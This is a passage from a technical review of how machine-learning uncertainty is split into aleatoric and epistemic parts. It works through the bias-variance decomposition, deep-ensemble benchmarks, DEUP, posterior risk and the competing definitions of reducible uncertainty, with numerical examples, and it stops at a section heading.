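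Now square both sides and average. The noise in a new outcome has a mean of zero and is independent of the training data. The middle part is a fixed number, and the last part also averages to zero. All the cross terms therefore vanish. By the law of total variance, the variance of ŷ splits again into variation between training sets D and variation between seeds γ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural variance}}$$

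The last three terms add up to the expected excess risk of a single network. This is the classical bias-variance decomposition with the variance split into two terms. Gruber extends the classical decomposition from squared error to all strictly proper scoring rules.

Suppose the true mean is 10 and there are only two possible training sets and two seeds. Networks trained on set A predict 4 and 6, and networks trained on set B predict 8 and 10. The average prediction is 7, so the squared bias is 9. The averages for the two sets are 5 and 9, so the data variance is 4. Each prediction differs from its set's average by 1, so the procedural variance is 1. The expected excess risk is the sum of these three terms, 14.

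A deep ensemble has only one training set. Trained on A, it predicts 5, with a squared error of 25. Trained on B, it predicts 9, with a squared error of 1. Its epistemic variance is 1 in both cases, and this term measures only procedural variance. Averaging the networks removes most of that variance from the final prediction, so the term measures roughly the part of the error that the ensemble has already removed.

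Bayesian methods also omit some bias, because posterior variance includes only as much as the prior implies. In the earlier example of an unknown mean with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the epistemic term after four observations was 0.5. Half of that is expected squared bias, which arises because the prior pulls every estimate halfway to zero, and the other half is data variance. This allowance for bias was far too small when the true mean was 5.

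### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

*Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses this decomposition to classify the sources of epistemic uncertainty. Its 2026 revision, a position paper, distinguishes five sources.

| Source | How it arises | Where it appears in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No function in the model class matches the true relation | Squared bias |
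| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the average fit away from the best function in the class | Squared bias |
| Data variance | Another training set would have given another fit | Data variance |
| Procedural variance | Random starting weights and the order of the data change the fit | Procedural variance |
| Distribution shift | The relation between inputs and outcomes differs between training and use | No term of its own |

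Deep networks can approximate almost any function, so their approximation error may be negligible, but their estimation bias is not. Early stopping, weight decay and dropout make the fitted function respond less to the particular training sample, which lowers the variance but raises the bias. Stronger regularisation may therefore reduce a network's epistemic uncertainty while increasing its excess risk.

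Jiménez and colleagues use a reference distribution to measure data variance and procedural variance together. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues introduced it in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) as the distribution of fitted parameters that one would get by retraining on new samples of data. Jiménez and colleagues also vary the random seed. The distribution depends on the model class, the loss and the optimiser, and Jürgens and colleagues caution that it need not count as the true epistemic uncertainty. It also leaves out bias, but in a simulation one can measure bias by comparing the distribution's average with the true mean.

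### The test on a known function

Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a function that is hard to learn on the left and noisy on the right:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = x^4$$

The x values come from a beta distribution that puts most of the points near 1. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1 the curve goes through about six full cycles, but only about 3% of the training points lie there. The noise in that region is tiny, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, so nearly all of the error there is avoidable.

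The reference distribution came from training ten networks with different random starts on each of 20 sampled datasets. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units. The comparison covered a ten-network deep ensemble and seven other methods, at training sizes of 50, 100 and 500.

On the left, the ensemble's predicted mean stayed far from the true curve. Its aleatoric estimate was much too high, because when a network fits the mean badly, the noise it estimates includes its own error. As the training set grew, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty fell, but the mean was still wrong and the aleatoric estimate still included the error. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a low epistemic estimate is no reason to trust the aleatoric one.

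The table gives averages over the test points. The bias is the absolute gap between the average prediction and the true mean.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
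| Dropout sampling | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

With 100 training points, the deep ensemble missed about 83% of the reference variance, and with 500 points it missed about 69%. These figures don't include bias. An average bias of 0.147 implies a mean squared bias of at least 0.022, three times the ensemble's epistemic variance.

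Jiménez and colleagues attribute the missing variance to data variance, because the ensemble's estimates were close to the procedural variance alone. This explanation is incomplete without a further assumption, because they also found that procedural variance exceeded data variance at almost every test point. An ensemble that captured all the procedural variance should therefore have missed less than half of the total at those points. A few points with very large data variance may dominate the average, or the ensemble may have missed some procedural variance too. Training time may also have contributed, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

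Training each network on its own resampled data should add some data variance, but it made no visible difference. At 500 points, deep evidential regression's noise estimates had an average error about eight times the deep ensemble's, and only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimates were worse.

Jiménez and colleagues describe a general tendency to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, but their results don't show this for every method. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights, gave epistemic values 29 to 103 times the reference variance. Both methods had biases similar to the deep ensemble's, so these values look far too high. Depeweg and colleagues treated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the gold standard, and its poor results here may mean that 200 sampling steps were too few for networks of this size.

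### The test on taxi trips

The second experiment predicts the logarithm of the duration of taxi trips in New York. The training set has about 1.2 million trips, enough to imitate drawing many fresh datasets. Jiménez and colleagues divided it into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. The methods being tested were trained on 1% of the trips, about the size of one subset.

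The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, which is 36% below the total but only 14% below the procedural part. It was too low for most trips (about 80% according to the text, 70% according to a figure caption). The estimates from dropout sampling and variational inference were 18% and 57% too low. The Laplace approximation's estimate was slightly above the reference, the Gaussian process's was five times too high, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was nine times too high.

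This result is better evidence than the simulation's that deep ensembles leave out data variance, because here the variance components sum to the total. But the practical effect is smaller. The noise variance was about 0.12, so including the missing 0.0046 would have raised the ensemble's predictive variance by less than 4%.

The taxi data are less informative about bias, because nobody knows the true mean duration of a trip. Jiménez and colleagues approximated the true noise with the average variance predicted by five networks trained on all the trips. The deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate differed from it by only 0.0004 on average, although the gap was larger where the estimated bias was high. The close average agreement is only partly reassuring, because if all these networks fail to learn some regularity in the traffic, both estimates count it as noise and the comparison can't detect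 the error.

### Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction

If no spread of predictions reveals bias, one can look at the errors themselves. Lahlou and colleagues' method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction or DEUP, trains a second model for this purpose. With a fixed dataset, the steps are:

1. Train the main predictor on the training set.
2. Apply it to held-out points and record its loss on each, such as the squared error.
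3. Train an error predictor e(x) to predict these losses from the inputs. With enough data, it approximates the main predictor's risk at x.
4. Obtain an estimate a(x) of the noise variance from some other source.
5. Report the difference, u(x) = e(x) − a(x), as the epistemic uncertainty.

For the fourth step, Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. If the outcomes have no noise, as in many computer simulations, a(x) is zero. If someone can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do in replicate experiments, the sample variance estimates the noise. For example, measurements of 4, 6 and 8 have a variance of 4 when the divisor is one less than the number of measurements. If neither applies, a user can set a(x) to zero and report the whole predicted error as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

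A system that gathers data as it goes usually has too little data to set aside a held-out set, so it tests the main predictor on each new point just before training on it. The recorded error therefore belongs to an older version of the predictor. To account for this, Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor extra inputs that describe the current training data, such as the density of training points near x and the variance of an ensemble or Gaussian process at x. Disagreement between models then helps predict the error instead of serving as the measure of it. In their experiments, x alone was not enough to predict the error well.

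In 2021 DEUP did well on problems where a system chooses its own data. Starting from 20 points, it consistently found the global maximum of the ten-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test with many local peaks, while a search guided by a Gaussian process got stuck. DEUP also learned faster than three alternatives on a simple reinforcement-learning task, balancing a pole on a cart.

Lahlou and colleagues then tested the uncertainty estimates themselves on a regression task, predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. DEUP's estimates correlated better with the actual errors than those of several other methods. Deep ensembles and dropout sampling consistently understated the errors. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on unfamiliar images of house numbers. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.43 for DEUP and 0.38 for a deep ensemble,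 but the two were equally good at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

None of these experiments tests the subtraction of a noise estimate. The optimisation problems had no noise, and Lahlou and colleagues set the noise estimate to zero in the drug and image experiments. The results do show that a second model can usefully learn to predict where the first one fails. On noisy data, however, the predicted error includes the noise, so it measures total uncertainty.

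A later benchmark was much less favourable to DEUP. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) compared the epistemic estimates of 17 methods on regression tasks with known answers, and DEUP was in the bottom two. A separate test measured whether models trained on white wines had higher epistemic uncertainty for red wines. The AUROC was 0.59 for DEUP and 0.97 for a deep ensemble.

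The comparison put DEUP at a disadvantage. The benchmark has no repeated measurements, so Wizgall and colleagues used a single noise estimate for all inputs, the average squared error on held-out data. Because subtracting the same number from every input's predicted error doesn't change the ranking, DEUP in effect ranked inputs by total error even where the noise varied. The error predictor also used only the inputs, without the extra information. The poor result is still relevant to the many users who have one outcome per input and no separate knowledge of the noise.

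### The noise estimate and the problem of circularity

The main practical difficulty with DEUP is that it needs an accurate noise estimate from outside the model. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the excess risk is 0.5. A noise estimate that is 10% too high reduces the estimated excess risk from 0.5 to 0.1. Predicting the error is also hard, because the squared errors in this example have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 6.3. Reducing the standard error of their average to 0.25 takes about 640 held-out outcomes at similar inputs.

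The variance output of a mean-variance network is the obvious source for a(x), but it is a poor one because it includes the squared bias. If the squared bias is 2 and the noise variance is 4, both that output and the error predictor tend toward 6. DEUP's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them, so it tends toward zero in the situation that motivated the method. Lahlou and colleagues list noise estimation without repeated measurements as an open problem.

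Some later methods avoid the subtraction. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) adapts an idea from classification by training a model to give two answers for each input and using their covariance as the epistemic uncertainty. Independent noise in the two answers adds nothing to this covariance. Fishkov and colleagues keep excess risk as the target but estimate it from the candidates' own predictions. In a one-dimensional test, their estimate rose outside the range of the training data, as it should. However, an estimate built from the candidates alone can't include a bias that all of them share.

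### Whether uncertainty is an error or a belief

A Bayesian can reject the definition of epistemic uncertainty as excess risk. Uncertainty describes what someone is entitled to believe given the data, whereas excess risk depends on a truth that nobody has observed. Someone who correctly guesses the capital of an unfamiliar country has made no error but is still uncertain.

Wizgall and colleagues make the same objection about regions with little data, where excess risk is zero if the prediction happens to be right. They propose to average the excess risk over all the true functions that remain plausible given the data. For squared error, the epistemic part of this posterior risk is

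$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\hat y)^2 \mid D\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)}_{\text{posterior variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid D]-\hat y\big)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

The posterior here is the correct posterior for the process that generated the data, not the model's posterior. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction the data allow.

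In the unknown-mean example, suppose the four observations average 2. The posterior then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. A model that predicts 3 has zero excess risk if the true mean is 3, but its posterior risk, excluding the noise, is 0.5 + (3 − 1)² = 4.5. A model that predicts 1 has a posterior risk of 0.5 on the same measure, whatever the true mean is. Posterior risk seems closer than excess risk to what people mean by uncertainty, and it still penalises a model for using its data badly.

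The correct posterior is known only in simulations, so posterior risk can be used to test methods, but users can't compute it in practice. Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known priors. Every method's epistemic estimates tracked the posterior variance more closely than the posterior risk, and they tracked excess risk for the true function only weakly. This supports the main criticism of the standard epistemic term, that it misses bias, even if one rejects excess risk as the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

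The Bayesian objection therefore succeeds against the definition but does little to defend the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble's spread is not an ideal reasoner's belief, and an engineer who uses the spread to decide whether to trust a prediction wants to know how wrong the prediction may be.

### Treating epistemic values as lower bounds

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat reported epistemic values as lower bounds. For a deep ensemble, the decomposition supports this advice if the user wants to know the expected excess risk of a single network, since squared bias and data variance can only add to the procedural variance.

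The advice is less reliable for the ensemble's averaged prediction, which is what people use. With many networks, the expected excess risk of this average is the squared bias plus the data variance. In the taxi experiment the data variance was about 0.0033, so the reported 0.0083 is a lower bound on that risk only if the squared bias is at least 0.005. The bias may well be that large, but checking this requires knowing the true means. The simulation suggests that the advice would be wrong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation.

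Held-out errors put an upper limit on the excess risk, apart from sampling error, because the average squared error at similar inputs estimates the noise plus the excess risk. Suppose an ensemble has an epistemic variance of 1 and an aleatoric variance of 9 for a group of inputs, and its mean squared error there is 10. The total variance matches the error, but the excess risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Repeated measurements at a few of those inputs would narrow the range by estimating the noise directly.

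## The view that what counts as reducible depends on what can be learned next

Repeated measurements at one input show how much the outcome varies when x is fixed, but x contains only what someone chose to record. Suppose that y = x + z, where z is +1 or −1 with equal chance and nobody records it. At x = 5, y is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A network that sees only x can do no better than predict a mean of 5 and a noise variance of 1, however many examples it trains on. If z is added to the dataset, a network that sees both inputs can learn to predict every outcome exactly, which reduces the noise variance to 0.

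The same variance of 1 can also be epistemic. Suppose the modeller knows that z matters but not how much, and writes y = x + bz, with a prior for b that has mean 0 and variance 1. Before any complete records arrive, the predictive variance for a known x and z is still 1. But b is a fixed, unknown number that a single record of x, y and z would reveal, so all of this variance is epistemic.

The new column helps only if z is known when the prediction is made. If z is the factory that made a bearing, a stamp on the ring can reveal it in advance. If z is a power surge that may happen next month, recording past surges will explain past failures, but the prediction for the next bearing will still have a variance of 1.

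### Noise relative to a model

Engineers discussed this problem before deep learning. *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) argued that the distinction depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) explains the view with a coin toss. People normally treat the result as aleatoric, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance.

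*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same claim about many practical sources of uncertainty, since a model that tracks more variables can explain variation that was previously treated as noise. The claim may not hold for every source. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no additional variable would predict when a radioactive atom decays. Few regression problems involve noise of that kind, though, so for most users the practical limit is what they can feasibly measure.

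What counts as reducible also depends on the task, as *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) emphasises. Today's exact air pressure over the Atlantic is a missing fact for someone forecasting tomorrow's rain, but someone estimating the average rainfall of the 2060s would treat such day-to-day variation as noise.

One response is to fix the list of inputs and consider only the effect of more data of the same kind. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper about classification, takes this approach and notes that measuring additional features can still reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Under this convention, z in the example counts as noise until it becomes an input. People often also assume that more data of the same kind will eventually remove all other uncertainty, but that assumption can fail.

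### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Suppose every bearing in the training data ran at normal speed. At high speed, bearings last 100 weeks if the lubricant holds and 20 if it breaks down. An engineer who considers both equally likely predicts a mean of 60 weeks with a variance of 1,600. All of this variance is epistemic, because whether the lubricant holds at high speed is a fixed fact. If that fact doesn't affect how long bearings last at normal speed, a million more records from normal speed will leave the variance at 1,600, but running one bearing at high speed will reduce it to zero.

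Young proves the general point with a similar construction. The outcomes are yes or no, so it is formally a classification problem. The input is 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal chance. At input 0 the outcome is a coin flip unrelated to J, and at input 1 it equals J. All n training points D_n have input 0, but the outcome to predict, Y_*, is at input 1. The entropy decomposition then gives

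$$\underbrace{I(J;Y_*\mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\ln 2,\qquad \underbrace{H(Y_*\mid J,D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}}=0\qquad\text{for every } n$$

Every possible training set is equally probable under J = 0 and J = 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. An observation at input 1 equals J, so it removes all the uncertainty. This proof also applies to the variance decomposition, where the epistemic term stays at 1/4 and the aleatoric term at zero.

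The conclusion also holds when input 1 is noisy. If the outcome there matches J only 90% of the time, the aleatoric term is 0.325 nats and the epistemic term is 0.368 nats. Data from input 0 still leave the epistemic term at 0.368 nats, but ten observations at input 1 reduce its expected value to 0.006 nats or less.

Young concludes that two standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One equates it with mutual information, which makes all the uncertainty in the noiseless construction epistemic. The other defines it as the part that vanishes with more training data. The uncertainty in the construction doesn't vanish, so under the second definition it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero.

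The proposed solution is to specify an acquisition class, a set of plans for collecting more data, and to call uncertainty reducible only relative to that class. This divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear with enough data from the training distribution. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear only with data from a different distribution. All the epistemic uncertainty is sample-reducible in the earlier example of an unknown mean, and mechanism-reducible in the high-speed bearing example.

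These three parts add up to the total only if the available plans can remove all the epistemic uncertainty. If no test rig can reach the high speed, the variance of 1,600 is epistemic, but neither kind of data can reduce it. Young's formulas allow for such a remainder, but the three-part division has no category for it.

### How far the result reaches

The uncertainty stays constant only if the training data contain nothing from the second region. Young proves that with any overlap it decays geometrically. In the noiseless construction, a single point from input 1 removes the uncertainty, so if a share η of the data comes from there, the expected fraction remaining after n points is (1 − η)ⁿ. For a share of one in a thousand, 90% remains after 100 points, 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. Collecting more of the same data therefore eventually removes most of the uncertainty, but it has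 little effect until n is comparable to 1/η.

The construction also assumes that the two regions are unrelated, whereas most regression models assume that nearby inputs have similar outcomes. Young covers this case with a Gaussian process trained on inputs between −3 and 3. One hypothesis is that the function has the same typical size everywhere, and the other is that it grows outside the training range and is typically 25% larger at x = 4. Data from inside the range cannot favor either hypothesis, yet the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome at x = 4 rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 observations to 0.01446 with 32.

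More data raised this term by making the two hypotheses' predictions more distinct. With few observations, both predict a value around zero and differ mainly in spread. With more, the model estimates the function well near the edge of the range, so one hypothesis might predict 0.8 at x = 4 and the other 1.0. Observing the outcome would then reveal more about which hypothesis is right.

However, this epistemic term counts only uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Uncertainty about the function given a hypothesis is counted in the aleatoric term, although most people would call it epistemic too. If each candidate θ specifies the whole function, the epistemic term is the total entropy minus the entropy of the noise. The noise variance is fixed here, and if the prior is correct, the expected total entropy cannot rise with more data, so the usual epistemic term cannot rise on average either.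 The experiment shows that one unresolved question can matter more as the rest of the problem becomes clearer, even though the model's overall uncertainty does not increase.

Many practitioners would object that they never meant "more training data" literally, only that some data could reduce the uncertainty in principle. Young replies that this already makes reducibility relative to an acquisition class, and that common practice relies on the literal version. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more data from the same distribution. Deep evidential regression uses a formula in which epistemic uncertainty falls as the amount of data grows. Many papers support an estimator by showing that its epistemic values fall as the training set grows.

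Kendall and Gal's depth experiment is an example of the last practice. Training on more Make3D images cut the epistemic variance on NYUv2's indoor scenes by two thirds, even though none came from NYUv2. Some of this decline may be justified, because the rules of perspective are the same in both datasets. But uncertainty about features that appear only in the indoor scenes should have stayed high, so the decline alone is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

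The criticism about data collection is less convincing for systems that can choose where to measure. Such a system would find high epistemic uncertainty at high speed and rightly request a test there. The standard measure misleads only if the system can't act on it, for instance because every available record comes from normal speed. This argument assumes that the system can compute the epistemic term accurately, which Young disputes for ensembles.

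### Reducible uncertainty as an expected fall

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two terms altogether. They start from a decision and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the model's own prediction. This is the generalised entropy from the discussion of losses, and for squared error it is the predictive variance. They then define the expected uncertainty reduction, which is how much the uncertainty would fall on average after m more data points:

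$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

Here p_n is the prediction after n points, h is its uncertainty and π is the plan for collecting data. The average is over the data the plan would actually produce. As m grows without limit, the expected fall becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible.

In the unknown-mean example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the predictive variance after four observations is 4.5. It would fall to 4.33 with four more observations, 4.1 with 32 more, and 4 with unlimited data. The reducible part is therefore 0.5. This equals the standard epistemic term because the model is correct and is updated by Bayes' rule. For the bearing at high speed, the reducible part is zero if the plan is to collect more records at normal speed and 1,600 if the plan includes a high-speed test.

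This definition requires a loss, a learning method and a plan, but not a second-order distribution, so it also applies to a single network. It describes how that particular network would change, including any mistakes it would make. Suppose someone fits a straight line with a constant noise variance to noiseless data from the curve y = x². The predicted variance settles at about 0.0056 if the plan spreads inputs evenly between 0 and 1, and at about 0.089, 16 times as high, if it spreads them evenly between 0 and 2. The irreducible uncertainty at x = 0.5 therefore depends on the plan, even without noise. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this dependence. They note that it can disappear for a correct Bayesian model with exact updating and dense data across the input space, but any error in the model or the updating restores it.

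The reducible part can be negative. A network that almost memorises its first five training points may predict a variance of 0.1 where the noise variance is 4. With unlimited data its prediction would rise to 4, so the reducible part is 0.1 − 4 = −3.9. This is an accurate forecast of how the network will change, but it is odd to call it part of the network's current uncertainty.

Estimating the expected fall in uncertainty is also difficult, because nobody knows what data a plan will produce. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest simulating the data from the model. An overconfident network would simulate outcomes close to its own predictions, so the simulation would not reveal that the network's variance is too small. They recommend paying less attention to the infinite-data split and estimating the fall for a realistic number of new points, where simulation errors are likely to be smaller.

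### Seven quantities with two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to researchers using two terms for at least seven quantities. They describe these quantities in terms of entropy, but the same problem arises with variance. Suppose someone fits straight lines to a curved relation, using labels from an old sensor with a noise variance of 4, and evaluates them with a new sensor whose noise variance is 1. At the input of interest, the best line has a squared bias of 2, and the predicted noise variance with unlimited data would be 6. The candidate lines currently predict an average noise variance of 5, and their means have a variance of 2.5.

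| Quantity | Label | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance that would remain after unlimited data | Aleatoric | 6 |
| Noise variance in the training data | Aleatoric | 4 |
| Noise variance in the evaluation data | Aleatoric | 1 |
| Average predicted variance now | Aleatoric | 5 |
| Fall in predictive variance with unlimited data | Epistemic | 1.5 |
| Variance of the predicted means now | Epistemic | 2.5 |
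| Spread of the model's parameters | Epistemic | Not in units of y |

The spread of the parameters can be large even if all the predictions agree. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the function the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the two terms of the entropy decomposition are the best estimates, given the model's own probabilities, of how much predictive entropy unlimited data would leave and how much it would remove. But with few data points, mutual information was an inaccurate estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, even for simple models that allow exact inference.

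Mutual information is still useful for choosing new data. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, it worked better than total entropy, although total entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall in uncertainty better. They argue that this is because mutual information more closely tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which matters more when collecting only a few points at a time.

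### The defence of two kinds

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues believe the dichotomy's alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". They hold that the split depends on a stated set-up, which determines whether one can add data, features or a richer class of models. The variance from z is then aleatoric if the inputs are fixed and epistemic if features can be added. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are clear once the set-up is precise, and they define reducibility relative to a resource such as data, model capacity or computation.

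This view is a good answer to the claim that the dichotomy is contradictory. Young's proof requires epistemic uncertainty to equal mutual information and also to vanish with more data from the same distribution, and a defender of the view can give up the second requirement. The view also handles the case of a straight line fitted to a curve, where the errors are reducible if the set-up allows curved functions.

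This view has a drawback, however. If reducibility within the set-up separates the two kinds of uncertainty, an engineer who can collect only normal-speed records must call the variance of 1,600 aleatoric, although nothing about the lubricant is random. The engineer could instead call it epistemic because it concerns a fixed fact, but then epistemic uncertainty is not always reducible. According to Young, Baan and colleagues observed in 2023 that the source of uncertainty and its reducibility are separate questions. The examples so far cover all four combinations of source and reducibility.

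| Source | The plan can remove it | The plan cannot remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fact | The unknown mean, with more observations | The lubricant at high speed, with only normal-speed records |
| Variation from case to case | z, if the plan adds a column for it | z, if nobody can measure it |

Two labels can follow either the rows or the columns of this table. The trouble comes from using them for both at once.

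### Conflicting definitions

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the definitions in use and concludes that popular ones directly contradict each other. Its definitions of epistemic uncertainty include the number of plausible models, the disagreement between models and a low density of training data near the input.

These definitions can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose that only two models remain plausible at one input, with predicted means of 0 and 10, while a hundred remain plausible at another, with predicted means between 4.9 and 5.1. The second input is more uncertain by the number of plausible models, but the variance of the means is 25 at the first and only about 0.003 at the second. An input far from all the training data has high epistemic uncertainty by the density definition, even if every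 model makes the same prediction there.

Sources also disagree on the synonyms for these terms. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty "systematic". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns against this pairing. Statistical uncertainty there shrinks as the sample grows, like the standard error of an average, so it can never be aleatoric. A physicist and a machine-learning researcher who both report "statistical uncertainty" may therefore mean opposite things.

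In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), Kirchhof and colleagues argue that two kinds of uncertainty are too few for chatbots that interact with their users, and propose a spectrum of uncertainties tied to practical tasks. For example, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method that classifies the ambiguity in a user's question as aleatoric, because it originates in the data, and then reduces it by asking the user what they meant. The user's intention plays the same role as z, since it looks like noise until someone asks about it.

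### Uncertainty about the domain as a third kind

Others would keep the two kinds and add a third. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, point out that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both describe the outcome for a given input, and neither directly measures whether the training data support predictions at that input. They call this missing element domain uncertainty and represent it by the density of inputs given the training data D:

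$$p(x,y\mid D)=\underbrace{p(x\mid D)}_{\text{domain}}\;\underbrace{p(y\mid x,D)}_{\text{aleatoric and epistemic}}$$

One of their arguments is that the mutual information of M networks can't exceed ln M, a limit that doesn't apply to the variance of the predicted means. Another is that the networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. This applies to both measures, because no measure of disagreement will detect an error that all the networks share.

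Aldomà and colleagues' evidence comes only from classification. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The epistemic values for the house numbers were not systematically higher than those for the CIFAR-10 images. When they removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results. The highest predicted class probability did better, and multiplying it by the true input density did better still. A user doesn't have the true input density, so the last result shows what a perfect estimate of that density could achieve.

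Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the density is very difficult for images and other complex data, and that generative models sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Density also depends on how the input is represented. If x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, its density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so x = 0.1 looks more typical. If the dataset records the logarithm of x instead, the densities at the same two points are 0.09 and 0.37, so x = 1 looks more typical.

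A low density does not always imply ignorance either. An engineer may know from physics how a bearing behaves at a speed that appears nowhere in the data. In the lubricant example, however, the density is low at the input where the records can't help. Domain uncertainty thus seems most useful as a warning that epistemic uncertainty may be high and that the ensemble may have missed it. It is less clearly a separate kind of uncertainty about the outcome, because the operator already knows the speed.

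*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) discusses ontological uncertainty, another candidate for a third kind, which concerns what the whole class of models leaves out. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-rings failed on a cold morning. The paper attributes the disaster to an analysis that underemphasized how the O-rings depended on temperatures outside the calibrated range. Lahlou and colleagues' excess risk would include the resulting error, but nobody could have calculated it from models that all omit this dependence.

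### Disputes about words and disputes about substance

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. All sides can agree that the variance from z is 1 without the extra column and zero with it, and that answering the lubricant question requires a high-speed test. Young calls the lubricant case mechanism-reducible, Sale and colleagues would make the label depend on the set-up, and Bickford Smith and colleagues would state the expected reduction in uncertainty under each plan. An engineer given any of these descriptions in full would run the same test.

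Researchers disagree about whose learning the numbers should describe. Young's epistemic term is defined for an ideal reasoner with the correct prior, whereas the expected uncertainty reduction is defined for the learning method in use. For the network that memorised its first five points, an ideal reasoner would still have plenty to learn, but the network's own uncertainty is about to rise. Young's term is the better guide to how much the data leave undetermined, while the expected reduction is the better guide to how retraining will change the network's error bars.

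The choice of measure can also change which data someone should buy. Suppose an engineer can buy 20 more records from one of two machines. Machine A has an epistemic variance of 100, but it comes from a speed that the test rig can't reach, so the new records would leave it at 100. Machine B has an epistemic variance of 10, which the records would reduce to 2. Ranking the machines by epistemic variance puts A first, while ranking them by the expected reduction in it puts B first. B is the better purchase if errors on the two machines are equally serious. To calculate the reduction, the engineer has to know which speeds the rig can reach, and the networks' predictions don't contain that information.

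## Does the learned variance recover the noise?

An engineer deciding what data to buy also needs to know how much of the error no data can remove. The usual estimate is the variance output of a mean-variance network, averaged over an ensemble. But the loss trains this output only on the distances between the outcomes and the predicted mean, which include the network's own errors in predicting the mean.

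### Noise plus squared error

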